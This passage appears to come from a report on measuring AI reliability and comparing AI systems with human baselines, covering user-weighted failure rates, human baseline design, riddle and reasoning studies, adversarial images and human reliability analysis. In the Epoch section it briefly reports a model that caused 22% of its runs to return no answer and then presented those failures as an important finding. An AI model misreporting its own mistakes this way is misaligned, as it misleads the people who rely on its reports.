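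Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If the key had marked three correct answers wrong, the uncorrected score would have been 46 out of 50, an apparent failure rate of 8% instead of 2%. A larger test with an equally faulty answer key wouldn't correct this.

Testers tend to find these mistakes in the answer key when they examine a strong system's apparent failures. But if they recheck only the answers marked wrong, corrections can only raise the score. They also need to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right, because the system and the key may have the same wrong answer.

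The rule of three also needs adjusting when the grader misses some failures. If the grader detects the same share s of every kind of failure, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n).

A criterion can also be too easy to satisfy. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light and can cross the intersection without changing speed. The car passes the test, but a reckless driving program would too. More tests like this would add passes without giving better evidence that the car drives carefully.

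### Reliable for whom?

In November 2026, Zhao argued that nobody can state a language model's reliability without specifying its users. People ask for different things, so they encounter the same weaknesses at different rates. They also have different requirements. A reply of "I don't know" may be acceptable to a researcher who will check elsewhere but count as a failure for a customer with an urgent question.

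The mathematics is simple. If a share wᵢ of a user's requests are of kind i, and the model fails on that kind with probability fᵢ, the user's failure probability is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's tasks were like the first test and the rest were like the second, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41%.

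Accuracy can also depend on how a request is formatted. In a study of Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, format changes that kept the meaning the same shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two people with the same task could therefore get quite different results if they format their requests differently.

This principle is much older than language models. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's perceived reliability varies considerably between users, and in 2000 they called for "user-centred measures" in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. The principle also follows directly from the definition of failure probability, because that probability changes with the reference distribution. How much real users differ is still an open question.

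In the formula, a user's failure rate is a weighted average of the rates for each kind of request, so it can't be higher than the rate for the worst kind or lower than the rate for the best. If a model fails about equally often on every kind of request, one figure is accurate for everyone. The GPT-4o example shows a large difference between two sets of tasks, but the mixtures of tasks are hypothetical. Zhao presents no measurements of how failure rates differ among real users and acknowledges that the proposed framework as a whole is untested.

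A company or regulator that wants to know how many failures a product causes each day needs the average failure rate over all users, but that average can be misleading when applied to a particular group. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 tests without a failure on requests sampled from all users, and 1% of those requests come from people writing in a less common language. The test supports an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the overall failure rate. But it includes only about 3,000 requests in that language, so the limit for those people is about 1 in 1,000.

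Testing every group separately quickly increases the number of tests needed. A developer who wanted to show that the failure rate was at most 1 in 100,000 for each of 100 groups would need 30 million tests without a failure. Zhao suggests statistical models that use results from similar groups to help estimate the failure rates of small ones, which reduces the number of tests but assumes that the groups are similar. A simpler option is to publish failure rates by kind of request, so that users can weight them by their own needs. This works only if the categories are narrow enough that the model performs about equally well throughout each one.

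Zhao's invented example of a customer-support assistant shows how a specific claim can determine when to stop testing. A company will accept the assistant for billing disputes only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Serious failures include materially wrong advice and false reports that a dispute is resolved. The test finds a failure rate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9%, so the company doesn't yet have enough evidence to accept the assistant. If the rate stayed at 1.8%, about 1,400 independent conversations in total would bring the limit below 2.5%. The company would still need to set a date for reassessment and bring it forward if the assistant, its customers or the grading rules changed.

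## What makes a comparison with people fair?

An AI system that fails on 20% of the questions in a test does better than people if they fail on 30% of the same questions. But the human failure rate depends on who took the test and under what conditions. People do worse when they have to hurry, haven't practiced or have little reason to try, and language models do worse when they can't write out their reasoning. If one side is tested under harder conditions, those conditions account for part of the gap between the scores.

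### Competence and performance

Psychologists who compare infants with adults, or apes with people, have long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone shows on one occasion under particular constraints. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines' failures.

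Babies drop their favorite toys, perhaps because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or perhaps because they can't control their hands well. To test their knowledge without requiring hand control, researchers showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. They knew that unsupported objects fall, but their ordinary behavior didn't show it.

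Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who grew up with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it is safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

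Unequal preparation skewed a comparison of people and language models on nested sentences. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", "holds" has to agree with "man" rather than "cabinets", and "are" with "keys", much earlier in the sentence. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe how Lampinen re-examined the result. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested without any preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

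The models also did well on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test, but those scores can only be compared with human scores on easier sentences. The experiment shows that the original gap was weak evidence of a missing ability, though it doesn't establish that a few examples in a prompt help a model exactly as much as a training session helps a person.

Even the way testers ask a question can hide a model's ability. Hu and Frank tested models on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Judging grammar on request is an extra task, and a model can be bad at it while still tending to write grammatically.

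### Excuses and impossible standards

Conditions can hide an ability, but that doesn't excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

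That reply is reasonable only because testers can check it. If counting is the obstacle, models should recover when they get help with it. If they don't, counting doesn't explain the failure. People also have to keep track of positions in the rearranged alphabet, so someone could argue that doing so is part of what the puzzle is meant to test. Testers should decide before the test which skills belong to the ability they want to measure.

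A hidden ability is also of little use to someone who needs a right answer. If a model can multiply but gives a wrong answer in the product that people use, the error counts toward its failure probability in that product. Competence matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a model could do with better training or tools.

Critics can easily hold machines to a standard that people would not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of human ability. It argues that critics have been skeptical of machines' scores but have paid far less attention to how researchers choose and score the people in the comparison. For example, a critic should find out how many people would finish a 255-move puzzle without a mistake before taking one illegal move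 as proof that a model can't reason.

Millière and Rathkopf warn about a related bias, dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. A model that uses an unfamiliar but general procedure for addition can add, while one that has memorized a table of sums can't, because it will fail on sums that aren't in the table. Testers can tell the two apart by giving the model new sums, whether or not its procedure resembles a human one.

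### What to match and report

The human scores behind researchers' frequent claims that models are "super-human" may be unreliable. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. They propose a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines.

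At least nine conditions can distort a comparison if they differ between people and machines.

| Condition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Items | One side gets an easier sample of questions |
| Instructions | People can ask what an unclear task means, while a model has to guess |
| Practice | Only one side sees examples or gets feedback |
| Time | A short limit favors whichever side starts faster |
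| Tools | Only one side can search the web or run code |
| Answer format | Fewer options make lucky guesses more common |
| Number of attempts | A 40% chance of success on one attempt becomes 78% with the best of three |
| Incentives | People on a flat fee may hurry through the questions |
| Scoring | A grader rejects a right answer from a model because of its format but accepts it from a person |

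*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* also recommends using the same individual trials for both and testing enough people who are new to the task.

Incentives are harder to match, because money doesn't motivate a model. Testers can at least report what they paid people. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well people solve the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test long used to compare people with AI. The paper cautions that its averages describe workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site at a given rate of pay. The averages might have been different if the researchers had paid only for correct answers, put people under more time pressure or recruited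 from a broader population.

### Why identical conditions may not be equivalent

Psychologists who study learning reward rodents with water and human adults with money. Giving rodents money too would make the conditions identical but the comparison useless. Firestone recommends giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, or giving each a different task that tests the same thing.

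Human limits explain part of a well-known difference between human and machine vision. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. The classifier receives the exact numbers in the image file, while a person sees the image on a screen through imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for changes that still fooled them. Those changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people, and people who got only a brief look called it a dog.

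Classifiers also give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless to people. One classifier labeled gray bars on a swirling background "crossword puzzle". But it had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the list, the people agreed with the classifiers more often than they would have by chance.

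A fair comparison sometimes needs different test items for people and machines. Ullman and colleagues chose pieces of photographs by testing people, whose recognition collapsed when the pieces shrank to a particular size. Neural networks shown the same pieces lost accuracy gradually, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people recognize objects in a fundamentally different way. When another team chose pieces by testing the networks instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply as people's had. People and networks still relied on different parts of the pictures, but that difference is smaller than the one Ullman and colleagues had claimed.

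Some differences remain under fairer conditions. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which is easy for people, and all nine scored at or near chance. Neither eyesight nor a restricted list of labels could explain this, so Firestone considered it a deep difference. Kim and colleagues attributed the failure to a basic limit of networks in which signals travel only forward. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later found that feedback connections might not be necessary for visual reasoning. A fair test can show that particular networks fail, but showing that every network of that design would fail requires more evidence.

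Tools also make equivalence hard to define. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, because people use it that way and outsiders often can't separate the parts. Tests of people usually restrict tools, so testers have to decide whether a model's built-in ability to run code is more like a person's calculator or more like part of the person's mind. They can avoid the choice by testing both sides with and without tools and reporting all four scores.

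### Four human scores for the same pictures

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much a human score depends on viewing conditions in visual question answering, where a person or model answers a question about an image. They first checked 101 papers that had introduced tests of this kind. Of these, 52 reported no human evaluation, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution. Some of these human studies may have been careful, but nobody can reproduce them from the papers.

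The researchers then ran 35,136 trials with 153 people. They took 96 questions from each of ten existing tests and reduced every question to two possible answers. One hundred people answered online, 20 answered in a laboratory, and 33 took a version with the original answer options. Some trials showed the image for 80 milliseconds, generally too brief for the eyes to move, and others let people look as long as they liked. In half the conditions, people also saw the question before the image.

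| Condition | Viewing time | Question before the image? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | Own pace | No | 75.8% |
| Guided search | Own pace | Yes | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance helped much more when people had time to look. On RealWorldQA, one of the ten tests, the best and worst conditions differed by 24.4 percentage points.

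The researchers gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen did better than people who had only a glimpse, but only six of those also did better than people in the guided search. Whether the remaining seven of the thirteen did better than people depended on how people had seen the pictures. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition. Viewing conditions therefore matter most when the scores of models and people are fairly close.

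Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard because it best matches the way testers evaluate these models. But it doesn't show the best that people can do. On V*, a test about small details in large images, people scored 60.6% in the guided search, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The participants couldn't zoom in, and the largest images were only 6.7 inches wide, so some details may have been too small to see. A model that scored 80% would be well above the guided-search score but well below the published one.

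For Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, the published score of 89.5% is close to the 87.5% that the researchers measured. For MMVP, a test of fine visual distinctions, the published score is 95.7%, while the researchers measured 82.5%, even though the published scoring was stricter, requiring correct answers to both questions in a pair. These comparisons are approximate because the published scores cover the full tests in their original format.

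Answer format also had a large effect. On 192 questions, accuracy in the guided search fell from 73.6% with two options to 57.8% with the original two to five. Most of this drop probably comes from having fewer lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess at random, then

share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 50% with two options and about 25% with the original options. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 47% of the answers with two options and about 44% with the original options. Real guesses are seldom completely random, because people can often rule out an option, but the calculation shows that people may have known nearly the same share of the answers in both cases.

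Testing people under different viewing conditions also helps to describe models' mistakes. Six of the models process the image and the text separately, and the other 14 process them together. The six models' mistakes overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the image. SigLIP, for instance, disagreed with the majority of these people on about 370 of the 960 questions, compared with about 430 if its errors had been random. The other 14 models' mistakes overlapped more, on average, with those of people who had looked at their own pace. The overlap was modest, and low accuracy alone could explain most of the resemblance between the six models and the people who had only a glimpse. Missing the same questions also doesn't show that people and models see in the same way.

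Having models imitate people didn't work, though it would be cheaper than recruiting participants. Twelve models were asked to predict what a person would answer in each condition. Their accuracy varied by at most 3 points between conditions, compared with 14 points for real people.

### Which people?

"Better than people" can mean better than a typical adult, a trained worker, an expert or the best of several experts. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and reporting the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms. This is more informative than reporting a win or loss.

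For skilled work, even a score better than a very high percentage of adults can mislead. Far fewer than one adult in 100 is a radiologist, so a system could read X-rays better than 99% of adults and still be worse than every radiologist. A hospital would need to compare the system with radiologists, and a company that wants to automate routine work would compare a system with the trained staff who do that work now. Similarly, a driverless car may drive better than the average driver but worse than a model of an attentive driver.

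*H-ARC* distinguishes the average person's score from whether any person can solve a problem at all. The two can differ widely. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the average score is 30%, but the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. So "most people fail this puzzle" and "people can solve this puzzle" are both true. If testers count a puzzle as solved by people when any of ten people solves it, they should also give the model ten attempts.

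Published human scores are often meant to show that people can solve the tasks. According to Kang and colleagues, that was the only purpose of the high human scores for V* and MMVP. Anyone who later uses those scores to represent an ordinary person under ordinary conditions is making a different claim.

### When the winner depends on the clock

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents and people to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch and running the experiments. The score was the weighted share of requirements met, from a detailed list written for each paper with one of its authors.

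The researchers recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. The researchers compared them with o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and pulled ahead after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

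With a limit of an hour or two, o1 would have outscored the participants. Researchers can avoid choosing a single limit by publishing scores at several points, as Starace and colleagues did. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an hour of work. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks, and their hours included experiments that ran overnight but not ideas that came to them between sessions.

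Other choices favored the people. Their score was the best of three attempts, which the researchers treated as an expert score, while the model's was an average over repeated runs. People could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the study compared experts who had AI assistants with an AI agent working alone. That may be the right comparison for an employer, since experts use such assistants at work, but it doesn't measure unaided human ability.

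PaperBench also shows that the same instructions can suit one model and not another. Most of the agents often stopped early, so the researchers tried a version of the agent software that made them use all their time and work in small steps. Across all 20 papers in the test, this raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Both models ran under the same conditions in each version, but which model scored higher depended on the version used. These models are long out of date, and the 24-hour crossover doesn't apply to current agents.

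### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has judged models by the standard it sets for its own employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% means the output meets every requirement Epoch would apply to an employee's work, so Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

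A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Even if the rest of the experiment were flawless, a person would still have to find that mistake.

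Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in the November round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. One likely reason for the difference is that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and in October the models had done worse on open-ended tasks that called for judgment. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because with 11 equally weighted tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one would change a model's average by 9 points.

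The choice of human standard mattered here too. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee when they analyzed a data center. The employee standard is also a requirement rather than a measured human score. If employees' first drafts sometimes fall short of it, a model could match employees and still score below 100%. Epoch could check this by having graders score employees' work on the same tasks without knowing who produced it.

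Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and that step is now partly automated. Removing the task keeps the test difficult but affects what the headline result means. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, every model will keep failing the remaining tasks, however much of the original work it has taken over.

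## Do people fail on the same problems as AI systems?

Comparing scores shows whether people or AI systems fail more often, but not whether they fail on the same questions or for the same reasons. This matters when a person checks an AI system's work, because reviewers are unlikely to catch mistakes they would make themselves.

Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If they miss the same 20, the person's review adds nothing. If they miss 20 different ones, the person could correct every one of the model's errors. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about four, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, puts these cases on one scale:

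κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of questions on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors are unrelated, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is 1 if they miss the same 20 questions, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and −0.25 if they have no errors in common. Two people don't share all their errors either, so a low kappa between a person and a model means little until researchers compare it with the kappa between two people.

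### Equal scores, opposite mistakes

In an experiment with riddles, people and AI systems had almost equal scores but made very different errors. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

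Nine models answered both versions of every riddle ten times. One hundred people from Princeton University's participant pool also answered six questions each, with no time limit.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | about 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 91% |

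On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. By contrast, 57.6% of people's errors on the real riddles came from taking the question literally.

Memorization explains part of the models' pattern. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The two models that did this best completed 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

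People's score on the real riddles is less certain. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, which gave people a score of 36.7%. They later accepted other logical answers, such as a cowboy arriving just after midnight, which raised the score to 50.5%. They also excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorized. This favors the models on the real riddles, but it can't explain why the models did worse than people on the altered ones.

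None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the averages don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 perform when they reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both versions, so not every language model has this weakness to the same degree.

### Questions that both get wrong

On other problems, people and models make many of the same mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems with two possible answers. In one, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, but it is easy to answer "south". People got 58% of the compass questions about nearby objects right and 64% of those about distant places such as cities, although the same rule applies to both. People averaged 71% across all the problems, where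 guessing would give 50%.

The models tended to do worse on the same types of problem as people. The accuracy of Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across 22 combinations of topic and question format. The correlation was weaker, at 0.40, across 96 individual questions that differed only in details such as the object involved.

The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, partly by avoiding mistakes that people often made. Gemma-4-12B, the closest match to people, got only 61%. Most of the 46 models were small, so the close match to people is weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

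Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. When people in a second group answered some of the questions twice, their odds of getting a question wrong the second time were 3.8 times as high if they had missed it the first time.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an incomplete story. In one problem, a stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The official answer is that the stew gets colder, but fewer than 1% of people chose it. When coffee replaced the stew, 79% chose "colder". People usually heat stew on a stove, so readers may assume the writer mentioned the stove because Ali is heating the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely answer. If people and models both read the story this way, they are interpreting it similarly rather than failing to understand heat.

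The same items can also be hard for both a model and people even when the model scores far lower. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of 20 short programs in an earlier study. Each program came in five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with its steps broken up and rerouted, and one with both meaningless names and rerouted steps.

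For four reasoning models, accuracy on each item had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with the students' accuracy. For three models without reasoning training, the correlation was 0.10 or less. The highest correlation was for Phi-4 Mini, which got only about 4% of the answers right, compared with 31% to 40% for the students. Even a correlation of 0.47 explains only about 22% of the variation between items. All seven models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the study doesn't cover current frontier models.

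The length of a problem may affect models more than people. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, adapted detective cases from a board game and gave them to five students and a range of models from 2025 and earlier. Players answered questions after the introduction and again after reading about each new location, and a grader scored every answer from 0 to 3. GPT-5 averaged 2.10, GPT-4.1 1.45 and the students 1.43.

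Both models did worse relative to the students on longer cases, which ranged from 1,900 to about 4,000 words. The regression coefficients for length were −0.42 for GPT-5 and −0.43 for GPT-4.1, and the uncertainty intervals only just excluded zero. The 37 questions came from only 11 cases, and all the questions about a case share its length, so one or two unusual cases could have produced the effect.

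### Different reasons for the same answer

People and models can also reach the same right answer in different ways. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People saw pictures, while the models usually received a table of numbers, each standing for a color.

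With access to programming tools, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. The researchers also examined the rules that people and models gave in words. About 27% of o3's correct grids, and about 7% of people's, came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended.

In one puzzle, where numbers stood for colors, the solver had to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colors happened to be numbered, so the same rule could fail on the same picture with different numbers.

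The gap between people and o3 may be smaller than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify the rules behind roughly 19% of the people's correct grids. If all of those rules were wrong or unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. Some of them probably were, but it's unlikely that all were. People also never saw the numbers, so they couldn't use that kind of shortcut.

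When the models received pictures, they worked out more of the rules than their accuracy suggests. With tools, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so in some cases it found the rule and failed to apply it. The three models in this comparison date from 2025, and later models may handle pictures much better.

Shared mistakes are only indirect evidence that people and models fail for the same reasons, so Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use. Some heads responded mainly to relations that affect the answer, such as "north of" rather than "south of". Others responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers much more than switching off the others.

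Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, like AI models, rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. Their experiment supports the claim about the open models they examined, but the evidence about people is less direct because nobody can switch off the corresponding part of a person's reasoning.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 reasoning records from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. When people got an answer wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent, and they commented more on their own uncertainty or ability. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when the answer was wrong. A reviewer who relies on signs of confusion would therefore catch people's mistakes more easily than models' mistakes. However, neither kind of record fully shows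 how the answer was reached.

### Inputs designed to mislead

People are much harder to fool than image classifiers, but they are somewhat affected by adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed such images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then had them choose between two labels.

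Changing a picture might cause errors just by making it harder to see. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a 38-person experiment that controlled for this by also showing each picture with the same pattern of changes turned upside down. The flipped pattern makes the picture about as noisy but should not push it toward the wrong label. The adversarial images raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points compared with this control.

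These changes were fairly large, up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and may have hidden useful parts of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with smaller changes and nearly 400 people in each. Participants could look at two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked, then chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The picture might show something other than a cat, so its obvious content didn't help them choose.

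People favored the version that the networks rated as more cat-like, even when no color value had changed by more than 2 steps. The effect was small, with estimated biases of 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Still, it shows that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns. The same kind of change can reverse a network's answer, but this result doesn't mean that people would mistake the picture for a cat.

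Other experiments have given conflicting results about how far the similarity goes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported agreement between people and classifiers across a wide range of strange images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that this agreement was weak, depended on the choice of images and labels, and fell almost to chance once those choices were controlled for. The 2023 experiments avoid part of this problem by comparing two versions of the same picture, but they measure something narrower.

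Misleading names in computer code are a similar trick in text. In the study by Le and colleagues, these names lowered the accuracy of the strongest model, a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, from 64% to 52%, while the students' average fell only from 40% to 38%. The most experienced students appeared to improve, from 40% to 56%, and no model showed the same pattern. However, judging from the percentages, the 56% figure probably comes from only 27 answers, so the improvement could easily be chance.

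### The missing human error rate

None of these studies can measure how often people make very rare errors. Suppose 40 people answer 50 easy questions each, and their true error rate is 1 in 10,000. The 2,000 answers will contain no errors about 82% of the time. By the rule of three, finding no errors would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1 in 670.

Researchers would need about 30,000 independent answers without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Measuring a rate of about 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% would take about a million answers, or almost 2,800 hours at ten seconds each. The riddle study had 573 usable answers from people, and the study of everyday reasoning had about 7,800. Answers from the same person also aren't fully independent, since some people are more careful than others.

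The usual safeguards in a psychology experiment can remove errors that matter when comparing people with AI systems. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 of their 162 original participants for failing attention checks or answering too quickly. This makes sense in a study of reasoning, but lapses of attention probably cause many of the rare errors people make on easy tasks, so a fair estimate of human reliability at work would have to include those errors.

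### Borrowing estimates from nuclear power and aviation

Safety engineers have long needed estimates of rare human errors. In human reliability analysis, they divide a job into small steps, assign each step a basic error probability and adjust it for the working conditions. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out THERP, one of the first widely used methods. Later methods include HEART, developed in Britain in the 1980s, and SPAR-H, which the Commission published in 2005. CARA adapts HEART to air traffic control.

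| Method | Task | Typical error probability |
|---|---|---|
| HEART | Familiar, highly practiced routine task | 0.0004 |
| THERP | Omitting an item from a short checklist that the worker ticks off | 0.001 |
| SPAR-H | Carrying out an action under normal conditions | 0.001 |
| CARA | Air traffic controller's slip of the tongue | 0.002 |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosing a problem under normal conditions | 0.01 |
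| HEART | Unfamiliar task done at speed | 0.55 |

Conditions can greatly change the probability of human error. SPAR-H multiplies the error probability for a diagnosis by 10 if there is barely enough time and by 2 if stress is high. Together, these conditions raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.2, or one diagnosis in five.

Engineers also allow for the fact that a second person may make the same mistake as the first. If each person misses a checklist item with probability p = 0.001, and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in a million times. Under what THERP calls moderate dependence, the chance that the second person misses it after the first has done so is

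(1 + 6p) / 7 ≈ 0.14

The chance that both miss it is then about 0.001 × 0.14 = 0.00014, or one in 7,000. The same problem arises when a person reviewing a model's answers tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

The probabilities in these tables are less precise than they look. Many come partly from expert judgment, and the THERP handbook gives uncertainty ranges that often extend a factor of 3 to 10 in either direction. The International HRA Empirical Study, completed in 2014, compared predictions from different methods with the performance of 14 nuclear control-room crews in a simulator. Predictions for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more. Fourteen crews were also too few to check the smallest probabilities, so the methods all depend on values that have not been measured.

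These values apply best to work that resembles the original tasks. If an AI agent is following a written maintenance checklist, a reasonable first guess at the human error rate is one omitted step in 1,000. That value assumes a trained worker and a well-designed checklist, and it may not account for workers who notice and correct their omissions. The tables have no entry for solving a riddle or predicting the output of an unfamiliar program, so researchers would have to measure those error rates directly.

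## How do driverless cars compare with people in dangerous situations?

US police crash records and government estimates of miles driven let researchers estimate human crash rates directly. Researchers compare driverless cars with people in two ways. In a scenario test, a car's software and a computer model of a human driver face the same simulated emergency. These tests can include emergencies that a car would seldom meet, but they don't involve real human drivers. In a crash-rate comparison, researchers count crashes per mile for driverless cars and for people in the same cities. This method uses data from people driving in actual traffic, but measuring how often serious crashes happen takes a great many miles.

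Most of the evidence of both kinds concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Responding to someone else's mistake

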